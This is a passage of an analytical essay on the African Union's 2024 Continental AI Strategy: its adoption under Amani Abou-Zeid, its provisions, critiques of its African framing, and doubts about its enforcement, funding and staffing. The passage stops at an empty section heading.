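# The African Union's Continental AI Strategy under Amani Abou-Zeid: reception and implementation

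## What did the Strategy ask for, and from whom?

The Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy ("the Strategy") is the African Union's first common policy on artificial intelligence. The African Union is an organisation of 55 African states based in Addis Ababa. Its Executive Council, made up mainly of foreign ministers, endorsed the Strategy in Accra, Ghana, in July 2024. The Strategy covers 2025 to 2030 and deals with how African governments should use, regulate and pay for AI, and how they should build up the data, skills and computing power it needs. Amani Abou-Zeid, an Egyptian who was then the Union's Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy, led the work on it. She left office in March 2025, so nearly all of the implementation fell to her successor, Lerato Mataboge of South Africa.

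### How the African Union makes policy

The Union's highest body is the Assembly of heads of state and government. The Executive Council answers to it. Specialised technical committees sit below the Council, each made up of the ministers responsible for one field, such as communication and digital technology. All of these bodies consist of member states. Amani Africa's *Mapping the Roles of the African Union Commission* (2023) contrasts them with the AU Commission, the permanent secretariat that carries out the states' decisions. Each commissioner heads a department there and can draft a continental policy and argue for it, but only the member states can adopt it.

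Not every African Union policy goes to the heads of state for approval. Under the *Decision on Streamlining of the AU Summits and the Working Methods*, the Assembly delegated its decision-making powers to the Executive Council, except on "key strategic issues". It also let the ministers' committees settle matters in their own field, so long as a decision has no financial or structural implications. The Strategy took this route, with communications ministers approving it in June 2024 and the Executive Council in July.

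The form of such an approval determines how far it obliges a government to act. An older edition of the African Union's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council* sorts the Assembly's decisions into classes. Regulations apply in every member state. Directives bind states to an objective but let them choose the means. Recommendations, declarations, resolutions and opinions are not binding and are meant to "guide and harmonise the viewpoints of Member States". The Assembly can punish a state that ignores the Union's decisions and policies without good reason, but it must first set a deadline for compliance and specify when sanctions would begin.

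In the Accra decision, published in the African Union's *Decisions* (2024), the Executive Council "endorses" the Strategy, "requests" member states to support its implementation and "calls upon" lenders and companies to fund it. The decision does not label the endorsement a regulation or a directive, and it sets governments no deadline. A paragraph near the top, which covers every item, says the decision should have no "financial, legal and structural implications to the Union".

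A government that ratifies a treaty takes on legal obligations, but ratification can take years. The African Union adopted the Malabo Convention, its treaty on cybersecurity and personal data protection, in 2014, and the convention came into force only in June 2023. The Strategy needed no ratification, so it avoided such a wait but has no legal force. It can take effect inside a country only through what the Union calls domestication, in which the government adopts the continental policy through its own strategies, laws, institutions and budgets.

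### Abou-Zeid's part

In 2019, communications ministers meeting in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, asked for a working group on AI to study, among other things, a common African stance. Their committee approved a conceptual framework in November 2023. In February 2024, the Executive Council endorsed it and told the AU Commission to speed up work on a full strategy. The Commission held online consultations in April and submitted a text to the ministers in June.

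According to the acknowledgements in the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), Abou-Zeid provided "leadership and guidance" for the Strategy, together with two of her senior officials, Kamugisha Kazaura and Waleed Hamdi. Souhila Amazouz, a senior digital policy officer, coordinated the technical team. A task force of experts from African Union bodies, regional organisations and United Nations agencies advised the team, and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, gave technical support.

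The ministers unanimously endorsed the text at an online meeting of more than 130 ministers and experts from 11 to 13 June 2024. Abou-Zeid told them, "Adapting AI to African realities is critical" (African Union, *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact*, 2024). She wanted AI systems to reflect the continent's languages, cultures and history, and presented the Strategy as a shared route to a competitive African AI market. The ministers also instructed the Union to organise a continental AI summit.

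The Executive Council met in Accra on 18 and 19 July. In an interview on the second day, carried in CGTN's *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost continent's advancement*, Abou-Zeid said the Strategy had been approved the day before. She described it as a guide for "all sovereign countries" and hoped that every member would write its own AI policy. She said seven had one. She also argued that there "must be rules and regulations to punish the negative use of AI". The Strategy contains no penalties and leaves enforcement to independent national institutions that it calls on governments to set up. The Union had by then sent the text to the United Nations as a statement of Africa's position, according to Arthur-Mensah in *AU Executive Council approves Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Africa*.

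Abou-Zeid's foreword ends with an appeal to governments to "accelerate the domestication of the strategy". She had served since 2017, by the dates in allAfrica's *Her Excellency Lerato Dorothy Mataboge Takes Oath As African Union Commissioner*, and commissioners may hold office for only two four-year terms, so she had limited time left to press the point. On 12 February 2025 the Executive Council elected her successor, Mataboge, who was then a deputy director-general in South Africa's trade and industry department. Mataboge took the oath and assumed office on 13 March (African Union, 2025). The Strategy was therefore written and passed through both groups of ministers during Abou-Zeid's term, which also covered the "preparatory activities" scheduled for 2024, but almost all of the first phase of implementation falls in Mataboge's.

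### Focus areas and action areas

The Strategy takes its aims from Agenda 2063, the Union's long-term development plan, and arranges them in five focus areas and fifteen action areas. The main body of the document also counts governance as a sixth focus area, while the summary treats it as part of managing risk. On the five-way count the action areas fall out like this:

| Focus area | Action areas |
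|---|---|
| Using AI's benefits | AI in public services; AI in priority sectors such as farming, health, education and climate adaptation; AI in private companies; support for start-ups |
| Limiting the risks | Laws and governing institutions; ethical principles; technical standards for safety and security |
| Building capabilities | Data and computing; reliable information and media literacy; skills; research |
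| Cooperation | Coordination within Africa; a larger African role in global AI governance; partnerships with other regions |
| Investment | More public and private money for AI |

The April consultations had covered the first four of these subjects. Investment had no consultation of its own.

Under each heading, the Strategy makes general recommendations and then lists actions, many of them modest in scale. For agriculture, it proposes supporting governments, raising awareness, and setting up centres of excellence to study how farmers already use AI and collect examples. It repeats these proposals, with small changes, for health, education and climate.

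The governance chapter recommends that governments first make sure their existing laws are in force, such as those on data protection, consumer rights, competition and intellectual property. They should then ask whether amending those laws could deal with harms from AI, and only after that look for gaps, such as labour protection for gig workers, standards for public purchases of AI systems, and the approval of AI as a medical device. The chapter also recommends open public consultation before governments adopt national AI strategies, which are their plans for developing, using and governing AI. It proposes that each country keep a public register of the AI systems in use there, listing the people they may affect, any incidents, and how to complain.

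### Requests to each actor

Most actions in the body of the Strategy begin with a verb ("Establish", "Develop", "Promote") and do not name who should perform them. A "Call for Action" near the front, addressed to four parties, comes closest to dividing up the work.

The AU Commission has the longest list. Its first task is to write a five-year Implementation Plan that allows for the large differences between member states in digital readiness and level of development. The other requests are these:

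- commission African-led research on the risks of AI to the continent's people, economies, labour markets and values, over the short, medium and long term;
- hold policy dialogues and strengthen cooperation between African countries;
- bring AI into the Union's development agenda and its partnerships with other powers;
- host a yearly conference on AI safety and security, and set up an expert group on peace and security;
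- devise new ways of financing AI and raise the funds;
- draw up an inventory of the continent's AI research centres and think tanks, and help them work together.

In Accra, the Executive Council also asked the Commission to hold an African conference on AI in 2025, write further AI strategies for critical sectors such as education, agriculture, health, industry, and peace and security, and submit the Strategy to the UN Secretary-General.

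The African Union gives member states "the ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning the Strategy into national policy. The Strategy asks each of them to write a national AI strategy, create institutions to govern AI, train AI specialists and give them reasons to stay in Africa, support start-ups, and invest in young people's digital skills. It also asks governments to declare AI a national priority, raise money at home (partly through partnerships with business), and develop flexible rules for the safety and security problems of advanced systems. The African Union's Accra decision is less specific about domestic policy. It asks governments to support the Strategy's implementation, promote it in international negotiations and ensure access to energy, but does not separately ask for national AI strategies.

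The other two lists are short. Private companies should invest in AI, work with innovators, and support African efforts to build datasets, computing capacity, skills and research. Development partners, the foreign governments and agencies that finance projects in Africa, should back the use of AI for the aims of Agenda 2063 and help member states build these same resources. The regional economic communities, groupings of neighbouring states such as ECOWAS in West Africa and the East African Community, have no list, but supporting tasks for them appear throughout the text, such as helping governments find gaps in regulation and encouraging investment.

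### Safety provisions

The Strategy's safety chapter defines AI systems as safe and secure when unauthorised or malicious people cannot get into them, data does not leak, and operators quickly find and contain any breach. This definition is close to ordinary computer security, but the threats the chapter goes on to list are broader. Borrowing from a British government paper on generative AI, it lists digital threats such as fraud, cyberattacks and images of child abuse; political threats, chiefly synthetic media that erode trust in elections and institutions; and physical threats, as AI enters infrastructure and weapons. It also describes a military feedback loop, in which a system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side raises its guard, and the other responds in kind. Elsewhere, the Strategy calls for the AU Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates on the "existential risks of AI",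 but it does not develop the subject.

To address these dangers, the Strategy proposes an Annual Conference on AI Safety and Security in Africa, where governments, companies and international organisations would share experience and discuss solutions. An expert group would assess what AI means for peace and security on the continent and strengthen Africa's voice in international talks on the subject. A centre of excellence would analyse risks to digital systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure.

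The most unusual proposal, in the governance chapter, is an independent regional AI Ethics Board that would review applications from research groups "seeking to develop novel, large-scale AI systems" that could significantly affect African societies. As written, this would be review before development, which few of the other actions attempt. The text does not define "large-scale" or specify who would appoint the board, whether developers outside Africa would have to apply, or whether a refusal would stop a project. The board is missing from the Call for Action and the timetable. The timetable does include a separate advisory board on AI, meant to give the Union and its members research and technical help.

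The endorsement did not create any of these bodies. The Accra decision recalls an existing moratorium on new African Union bodies and offices, and directs ministers' committees not to adopt structures or budgets that the Union's policy organs have not considered.

### Timetable and money

After preparatory work in 2024, the African Union divides implementation into two phases. The first, in 2025 and 2026, lays the foundations through governance frameworks, national AI strategies, fundraising, and training for staff at the Union, in the regional communities and in member states. The advisory board and the centres of excellence are also part of this phase. A mid-term review in 2027 is meant to refine the indicators and improve implementation, and the core projects start in 2028. The Implementation Plan has no due date, and the fifteen objectives for 2030 have no numerical targets. The Strategy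 does provide for an African AI readiness index and a public dashboard to track progress, and it expects member states to report on their own budgets and targets.

Section 3.2.2, on resource mobilisation, is three sentences long and specifies no sum, contributor or deadline. According to the section, the Union and its members "will invest in and work with all partners" to raise finance, technical assistance, data and knowledge. National AI strategies will mobilise the efforts of member states, and better knowledge sharing will give the Union a basis for engaging others and monitoring progress.

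In other chapters, the Strategy proposes a financing strategy, a regional fund for responsible AI that would combine public development money with private and philanthropic contributions, and two forums on "Financing Responsible AI for Africa" between 2025 and 2030. It also says that AI development in Africa should preferably rely mainly on money from African governments and companies, so that the continent controls its own capabilities. The Executive Council called on the African Development Bank, the World Bank and the African Export-Import Bank, among others, to raise funds for the Strategy.

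The Strategy contains no cost estimate for any single action, any phase or the work as a whole. The sums it does include are a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion to the African economy, an estimate of the possible yearly gain from generative AI of $110 billion to $220 billion, and figures such as AI spending in other parts of the world and the damage from extreme weather.

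## Is the Strategy as African as its admirers say?

Many commentators welcomed the Strategy, and several praised it for being African. *Beyond the good and bad*, from the Ugandan civic technology organisation Pollicy, reported that people in policy, data science and development work applauded the Strategy and thought it had arrived in time for Africa to join the global debate. Stephanie Gull, in Diplomatic Courier, drew attention to its African-centred approach and its reliance on cooperation between member states. CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, commended its "Africa-centric, development-focused approach". The sentence containing that phrase also appears word for word on the African Union's website, so it is weak evidence of independent approval.

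Admirers credit the Strategy with putting development first, drawing on African values and giving African states a common voice in global negotiations. They are largely right about development. By the African Union's count, 67 countries wrote national AI strategies between 2017 and 2023, mostly to strengthen private companies, competitiveness, research and skills. The Strategy covers these too, but ties them to Agenda 2063 and to needs such as farming and health. The other two claims are harder to settle. Abou-Zeid called the Strategy "guided by AU values" in an African Union press release, but did not show which provisions those values had shaped.

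### Turobov's study of 99 documents

The broadest evidence for the African framing comes from *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025), a study at the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy of 99 African Union policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024. The early ones are grandiose, and one describes AI as "the last invention of humanity". From 2019 the focus shifts to working groups, uses in farming and schools, and eventually instructions to write strategies for particular sectors.

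Turobov finds that the Union consistently rejects imported ethics and regulatory "mimicry". In 2018 it proposed a Pan-African Charter on Ethical AI. Its cybersecurity experts later declared that Africans must write their own philosophy, ethics and policy for AI, and in 2024 the Union demanded that AI governance reflect the perspectives of the Global South. The Union's documents mention China, Europe and the United States only occasionally, which Turobov takes as a sign that it wants to keep its diplomatic options open.

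Some of the Union's concerns come from African conditions. It presents start-ups as a substitute for states that cannot provide enough jobs. Each year 10 to 12 million young Africans look for work, but only about 3.1 million jobs are created. The Union also supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, citing their use in Libya and al-Shabaab's drone surveillance of African Union troops. Since 2022 it has warned that AI and mass data collection threaten journalists, a subject that Turobov thinks other regions neglect.

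Turobov's "strategic paradox" is the gap between the Strategy's ambitions and the means to achieve them. About 590 million Africans lack electricity, nearly 300 million live more than 50 kilometres from a fibre or cable connection, and 37% use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. The Union openly acknowledges these shortages and treats them as a reason to act, adopting policies early in the hope that they will attract the money and institutions needed to carry them out. Turobov admires the boldness but worries that the vision could become disconnected from what institutions can enforce, fund and sustain. He calls the targets for 2025 the decisive test, although the Strategy's first phase runs to the end of 2026.

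Most of the 99 documents are general digital policies or communiqués that bind nobody. They are good evidence of how the Union wants to present itself, but they cannot show that the Strategy's own rules are African in origin.

### A common voice in negotiations

From the start, the Strategy was meant to influence talks on the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital policy. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chairperson of the AU Commission, told the Executive Council in July 2024 that it would serve as an "advocacy instrument" in those talks. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, conclude from his speech that advocacy was the main purpose and that the Strategy can hardly count as an instrument for governing AI. Their conclusion goes too far, because the Strategy also calls for national strategies, institutions and legal changes from governments.

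Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire*, makes the best case for the Strategy's diplomatic use. The article responds to the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who divides digital power between an American model led by companies, a Chinese one led by the state and a European one built on regulation. Spiniello objects that this division treats other countries mainly as recipients of European rules, American platforms or Chinese infrastructure. The Strategy, in Spiniello's account, is an example of how African states can agree on priorities and coordinate their positions before negotiations reach their final stages. Spiniello reads it alongside the Malabo Convention, a declaration on freedom of expression and the Union's 2022 data policy framework. Spiniello does not present the Union as a fourth empire, but asks how it can influence norms when almost every state may take part in the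 talks but a few control the infrastructure, the agenda and the concepts.

The coordination came late for the Global Digital Compact. The UN released a first draft in April 2024, three months before the Accra endorsement, and member states adopted the final text in September. Its main results for AI governance were an international scientific panel and a global dialogue, which in Yilma and Wodajo's view left hardly any room for African "cultures, beliefs and values". The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, so African governments had two years to prepare a common position. There is little sign of African influence so far. According to iAfrica (2026), the Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi policy organisation, found in a report that Africa's growing capacity to regulate had not given it a meaningful say over global AI rules.

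### Governing through data protection law

Lawyers at the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, were more interested in how the Strategy would govern AI in practice. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori highlight the Strategy's calls for protection against algorithmic discrimination, independent reviews of AI systems (including impact assessments), and continuing research into which policies work, as well as the review of existing laws and the national strategies.

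In their view, data protection law already provides much of the regulation of AI. Some African laws restrict automated processing of personal data that has legal or similarly serious effects on people. Regulators in Senegal and Morocco have used their powers against facial recognition. A government with a working data protection authority can therefore act on some harms from AI before it has an AI law. *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* (2024) makes a similar case for using existing laws, and notes that electronic transactions laws already address accountability and human oversight.

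This approach suits countries with few specialist regulators, and it differs from the European Union's decision to write a separate AI statute. But the first African data protection laws drew directly on European ones, so the part of the Strategy that governments could use soonest relies on borrowed law. That part is also hard to reconcile with the appeal to community. *Beyond a buzzword* (University of Cape Town, 2025) describes the usual model of data protection as one in which each person controls their own data and consents to its use. Critics who draw on Ubuntu, an ethic that puts the community before the individual, reply that one person's consent cannot settle the collective interests involved, because data about one person affects others and its value comes from patterns across whole populations.

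### Foreign models and UNESCO's support

According to the governance chapter, African AI governance "will consider emerging best practices both within the region and globally". Its examples all come from outside Africa: the EU AI Act, Canada's proposed AI and Data Act and British AI regulation. Of the three, only the European act had become law when Yilma and Wodajo wrote. They argue that, without a clear African model, the passage encourages governments to look abroad for one. They also point to a meeting in March 2024 between African Union officials, the Strategy's drafters and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its reported benefits included a chance to share practices that could inform the Strategy.

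UNESCO was more closely involved. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), dated May, credits it with "Technical and Financial support", while the version endorsed in July thanks it for technical support only. The change does not show that the money was withdrawn, and the draft's acknowledgements give no amount. UNESCO staff are also listed as contributors, and the Strategy recommends UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, a method for judging how an AI system may affect people. UNESCO, which has its own AI ethics framework to promote, thus helped to fund and prepare a strategy that recommends one of its tools.

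Africans also helped shape UNESCO's framework, so it is not simply Western. According to Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, African specialists held six of the 24 places on the panel that drafted its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and 46 African states endorsed it. One panel member has written that a clause on living in interconnected societies was added partly to reflect Ubuntu.

Yilma and Wodajo also think haste weakened the text. They describe a rushed and opaque process that mostly took place between April and July 2024. The drafters could build on a conceptual framework that the ministers had approved the previous November. But they had a full draft ready in May, only weeks after the public consultations, which left little time to work out a position for 55 countries.

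### The appeal to Ubuntu

A common summary of Ubuntu is that a person is a person through others. The Strategy mentions it in brackets in its executive summary, where it asks for ethical principles that respect "values such as Ubuntu". The same list includes respect for human rights, many of which protect individuals against their communities, but gives no guidance for when the two conflict.

Kinfe Yilma, a law lecturer at the University of Leeds, thinks the Strategy's use of the word "respect" shows that its drafters treated AI as a threat to African values, when they could have used those values to define ethical AI. An earlier white paper from the Union's development agency had included a passage on "defining African AI ethics", but the Strategy did not take up that task. Yilma also finds it unclear how a developer would turn a general statement about human relationships into a design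 decision.

Yilma also doubts that Ubuntu can represent the whole continent. Even its supporters locate it mainly in southern Africa, and some definitions of African ethics leave out the Arab north. Of the five national AI strategies he examined, only Benin's contained similar ideas, and it did not use the word "Ubuntu". The evidence from these strategies is weak because he chose ones available in English, and digital ministries led the drafting of several. The omissions may therefore reflect who wrote the strategies more than what people in those countries value.

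In the abstract for his 2025 seminar talk *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Anye Nyamnjoh warned that people in the wider debate on AI ethics often reduce Africa's contribution to Ubuntu alone, and that invoking Ubuntu uncritically risks tokenism.

Vincent Okonkwo, a Harvard-trained lawyer writing in BusinessDay, objects on different grounds. He argues that a strategy does not become a credible African one "because it contains the word 'Ubuntu'". He wants an honest account of shortages of power, computing, skills and finance, and costed plans for overcoming them. Instead, he says, continental and national policies have fallen into an "imitation trap", repeating Western talk of trustworthiness and human-centred AI with little on how to build or deploy anything. He is also unimpressed by the enthusiasm for language models in African languages, since adapting a system for African users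 does not give Africans control over its design.

Okonkwo's complaint about honesty is unfair to the Strategy, which discusses Africa's lack of data, computing power and skilled people at length. He is right that it contains no costings. His standard is a useful alternative to Yilma's, because a strategy could meet it by fitting the conditions in which African governments work, even without any distinctive ethics.

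### Copying and borrowing

In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (June 2026), Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, a research fellow at CIPIT, criticise draft bills in Kenya and Ethiopia for adopting the European Union's risk-based approach, which bans the most dangerous uses of AI and sets requirements for less risky ones. They argue that this approach, though not bad in itself, assumes mature digital markets, well-resourced regulators and consumers who know their rights. Many African countries have already passed data protection laws modelled on Europe's without setting up or properly funding the bodies that should enforce them, and Yilma and Mutung'u expect the same to happen with AI laws.

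The article, which Stuff (2026) also carried, argues that governments should begin with how companies and public agencies use AI in Africa, who controls the data and who is harmed when systems fail. It says African governments do need AI legislation, but should seriously consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive fields such as healthcare until they have a better-adapted approach. It also notes that Ethiopia and Rwanda have used AI in screening for tuberculosis and cervical cancer. A moratorium could therefore harm patients where doctors are scarce, a risk the article does not weigh.

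Their argument applies only indirectly to the Strategy, because their main target is national legislation. Yilma also wrote or co-wrote three of the critiques discussed here, so those three are not independent of one another. Other researchers also see this European influence. Pollicy (2025) attributes the similarity of African AI strategies partly to the "Brussels Effect", the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. In their November 2026 paper *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, Okolo, Abiero and Musoni add that the EU's AI and data protection laws have extraterritorial reach, and that competition between the United States and China also shapes African choices.

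But a government can borrow a tool and still decide what to use it for. Africans can use an impact assessment designed in Paris to examine effects on Kenyan farmers or Wolof speakers, provided they choose the questions and act on the answers. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input for the global dialogue* likewise favours common high-level principles, such as fairness and transparency, with governance models that African countries design for their own circumstances. The Strategy largely fits this approach. It recommends risk-based regulation, but it tells governments to start with their existing laws and does not ask them to reproduce the EU AI Act.

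I find this reply convincing as far as aims go.

The Strategy is weaker on means, because a borrowed law works only where someone can enforce it, and the record on data protection suggests that enforcement is often lacking.

### Distinctive and common provisions

Much of the Strategy would look familiar in any other region. AI strategies commonly include skills programmes, research funding, support for start-ups, better datasets, more computing power and technical safety standards. They also commonly include principles such as fairness, transparency, accountability and respect for human rights, which the OECD and UNESCO had set out years earlier. Other regions cooperate on AI too. The Strategy cites a guide to AI governance from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Santiago Declaration, which 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries supported in 2023.

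The Strategy's distinctive provisions concern African priorities and control more than ethics. They include the link to Agenda 2063, the preference for African finance and the call for African-led research on AI's risks. The Strategy also proposes shared African data pools and a regional instrument for moving data across borders, which would give smaller countries access to more data than they could collect alone. The proposed AI Ethics Board is unusual, but it does not depend on a specifically African ethic.

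The Strategy leaves that ethic to future guidelines adapted to the African context, which it calls for by 2030. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Union's human rights body, published a draft study in April 2025 that also called for African values in AI design. Yilma points out that the study left African states and other "stakeholders" to identify those values. In June 2026 a group of African and European organisations began a four-year project to bring African perspectives into global AI rules, according to Whitehead's *Pan-African Research Consortium Launches 4-Year AI Governance Project to Centre African Values* (2026).

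## Can the African Union enforce, fund and staff the Strategy?

Many critics accept the Strategy's aims but doubt the means of achieving them. Turobov feared that African institutions could not enforce, fund or sustain its vision, and other writers have since pressed each of those points. Governments can ignore the Strategy, its actions have no budget, and the AU Commission may lack the staff to carry out its share.

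### Enforcement and the Malabo Convention

Paul Kimumwe, of the African digital rights group CIPESA, argued in 2026 that the African Union has a history of adopting texts that governments then neglect. His main example is the Malabo Convention, which took almost nine years to come into force. By his count only 16 countries have ratified it, while 40 have passed data protection laws of their own. A protocol on the rights of people with disabilities, adopted in January 2018, took six years to reach its fifteenth ratification. Kimumwe blames political leaders who fail to act and sometimes never wanted to. He fears that AI strategies will be neglected too.

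His figures are better evidence that governments were willing to legislate on personal data without an African treaty. At least 24 countries must have passed a data protection law without ratifying the convention. The Lawyers Hub report, as summarised by iAfrica (2026), puts the number of laws higher, at around 45, and counts 39 working data protection authorities, up from fewer than ten in 2015. The convention had no legal force for much of that time. It may still have influenced these governments, since a government can copy a treaty's provisions without ratifying it, but the totals do not show how often that happened.

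This is fairly good news for the Strategy, because it calls for national action and needs no ratifications. Measures that require countries to do the same thing are harder. The Strategy proposes a regional instrument for moving data across borders "in line with the Malabo Convention", but that convention is a weak basis for a regional instrument because it binds only 16 of the Union's 55 members.

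A binding AI treaty would probably have done no better. Kimumwe himself mentions the Maputo Protocol, the Union's treaty on women's rights, to which at least nine countries expressed strong reservations. Members also differ widely in electricity, broadband, skills and data law. Rules strict enough to make a difference in Egypt or Kenya could be impossible to apply in a country with no data regulator, so a treaty that every member could comply with would require very little. Enwereazu (2025), in *AI and Security in Africa*, treats the Strategy as a guide to help governments write policies consistent with continental goals, but concedes that the results will depend on each country's political will.

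If the Strategy is a guide, though, its vagueness is a more serious fault, because regulators and courts can fill in a vague law, while a voluntary text is useful mainly for its detail. Enwereazu finds that the Strategy endorses transparent AI systems without explaining how to achieve transparency. It also lacks practical guidance on counter-terrorism, although extremist groups have begun experimenting with AI for propaganda and video editing.

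Independent oversight is the hardest thing to get by persuasion. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, a policy brief from the Stimson Center in Washington, found that the independent national institutions the Strategy calls for did not exist yet. Kenya has a task force, Mauritius a working group, and Zambia and Egypt national councils, but these are all government bodies with limited mandates. Data protection laws provide some oversight. Tombe and Kilungu want more oversight because the state itself sometimes misuses AI. During Kenya's tax protests in 2024, networks of accounts spread pro-government hashtags with AI-generated images. In Ethiopia, a former state minister posted an AI-generated video urging the country to acquire Assab, a port in Eritrea.

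The Commission can help a government set up an independent watchdog, but a government that benefits from having none has little reason to ask, and the Strategy does nothing to change that. Tombe and Kilungu suggest that states short of money make an existing institution independent and give it the job, which would be cheaper than creating a new one. Governments could then no longer use cost as an excuse, but they would still have to be willing to accept oversight.

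### Funds announced and money paid

The Strategy states a preference for African funding but acknowledges that African private finance for AI "remains insignificant". It also says that the African Union plans to seek financial and technical assistance from foreign governments, international institutions and global companies. The preference and the plan are compatible if outside funding is a temporary step towards African funding. But the Strategy does not set a share for either source, a date by which African funding should take over, or a limit on what outside funders may receive in return.

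Since then, African leaders and lenders have announced large sums. The largest is the $60 billion Africa AI Fund, announced in the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025. According to TechArena's *Global AI Summit Launches Africa’s AI Declaration and $60B Innovation Fund* (2025), the declaration had 54 signatories, including the African Union. Other reports give a figure of 52 countries. The Union signed the declaration but did not run the process. The Kenyan company Qhala, a Rwandan technology centre and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments separate from the Union, brought the countries together.

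ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund* reported that the fund is meant to combine public, private and philanthropic capital. Nine months after the summit it remained "largely on paper", according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). Nobody had settled who would contribute, how the fund would operate or how it would guard against corruption. This account comes from a single news report, and the position may have changed since January 2026.

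The African Development Bank has come closest to answering the Executive Council's appeal to lenders. In February 2026 the bank and the UN Development Programme launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative. eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026) describes the initiative's aim as mobilising "up to $10 billion" and creating 40 million jobs by 2035. The $10 billion is what the partners hope to attract, and the Commission would not control the money because the bank is a lender with its own shareholders.

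Members of the East African Community have committed to setting up a regional AI fund, again using a blend of finance, iAfrica reported. A report by the Lawyers Hub and France's public development bank, Agence Française de Développement, recommends a $200 million fund over five years to build African governments' capacity to govern AI, but the proposal is unfunded. Spread evenly over 55 countries, the money would come to about $730,000 each per year. The proposed fund is tiny compared with $60 billion, but it is the only one of the four aimed directly at governance, the main focus of the Strategy's first phase.

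None of these announcements amounts to a payment, and the money that has demonstrably reached African Union work on AI is much smaller. According to IT-Online, the African Development Bank gave technical and financial backing to a five-day workshop in Lusaka, Zambia, which the Commission organised with the African Capacity Building Foundation. The workshop taught officials from member states to use AI in monitoring and reporting on Agenda 2063. The Social Science Research Council notes that development agencies are also "heavily investing" in African AI research and digital governance. Much of that money can reach universities, civil society groups and governments without passing through the African Union.

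Private investment is unlikely to fill the gap evenly. At a conference in May 2025, Mataboge said that Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt had received more than 83% of African AI start-up funding in the first quarter of that year. That left less than 17% for the Union's other 51 members. The African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025) records that she also named the funding gap as one of four critical obstacles, along with digital infrastructure, skills and data.

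The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty* takes the financial criticism furthest, arguing that governance ambitions "will remain aspirational" without massive investment in power, connectivity and computing. This is true of building AI in Africa but overstated for regulating it. A regulator can act against facial recognition without a data centre, as Senegal and Morocco have shown. It still needs money for salaries, lawyers and technical staff, which cost far less than power stations but attract fewer investors.

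### The agreement with Google

On 17 February 2026 Mataboge signed a memorandum of understanding with Google at the Union's headquarters. The African Union (2026) presented it as a way to build "Africa's sovereign digital capacity". It covers AI and cloud infrastructure, skills, research, start-ups and small firms, and policy and governance. Google also announced an AI training programme for African public officials and a goal of training three million students and teachers by 2030. It offered free access to two of its AI products, Gemini Pro and NotebookLM, which now support languages such as Amharic. The Union's announcement does not include a funding amount.

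The Commission had good reasons to sign. Its deputy chairperson, Selma Malika Haddadi, has said that Africa has 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, and no African supplier could soon make an offer on this scale. Google already funds a hub that aims to extend AI to more than 40 African languages. Tombe and Kilungu welcome this work as a way to improve literacy and technical skills.

But several of the Union's largest members see dependence on American technology companies like Google as a threat to security and sovereignty. Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have all taken this position in draft AI policies, iAfrica reported, and South Africa took it in a draft it later withdrew. According to TechTrendsKE's *The African Union Turns to Google on AI as Global Investment Accelerates*, training under the agreement might produce officials who can press suppliers on liability and write realistic procurement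 rules, but it might also "normalize dependence on a single ecosystem" and leave computing and data governance beyond African control. Jani (2026) studied the question in Kenya, without discussing this agreement, and warns in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* that digital sovereignty can in some cases deepen dependence.

The policy and governance part of the agreement deserves the most suspicion, because Google sells AI and cloud services and the officials it trains may later buy or regulate them. Much depends on whether the courses cover rival and open models, who holds the data that new users generate, and whether the Commission can make similar arrangements with Google's competitors. The Union's announcement does not settle these questions. A free product from a foreign company is also hard to reconcile with the Strategy's preference for African investment, except as an interim measure,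 which the text never describes.

### The Commission's own staff

The Strategy acknowledges that the Commission lacks expertise. It calls for more internal capacity at all levels, "especially at the AU", so that staff can study AI's economic and social effects, draw up an African risk profile, organise events and monitor progress. It also recommends training for the Union's own agencies, and new or strengthened units to help governments adopt the Strategy. It does not say how many posts this would require. Because the Accra decision was to have no financial or structural implications for the Union, the Commission received many tasks without a promise of staff to carry them out.

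There are small signs that the team is small. Souhila Amazouz, who coordinated the technical work on the Strategy, also moderated a panel at the May 2025 conference and was the contact for enquiries about it. She may equally have taken on these roles because she knows the subject. The training announced so far is mainly for governments. The Lusaka workshop was for member states, and Google's programme is for public officials across the continent.

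The Union's absence from some international talks is stronger evidence of a lack of staff. The Union supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, but Tombe and Kilungu report that it took no part in the 2024 United Nations meetings on them, although 17 African states, the European Union and African civil society groups did. Part of that year came before the Strategy, and a lack of staff is only one possible explanation.

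The best reply is that the Commission can rely on other bodies. In April 2025 the African Union (2025) reported that it was helping governments through its development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, and its specialised institutions. It also reported that, under the related 2022 data policy framework, 22 of the 35 countries that had expressed interest were receiving technical support. This is the Union's own count and does not measure the quality of the support. Still, it suggests that a voluntary framework can reach a good number of countries within three years when the Union has specific help to offer. AUDA-NEPAD also produced an AI roadmap for 2025 to 2030, the same years the Strategy covers.

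### Seven tasks, checked

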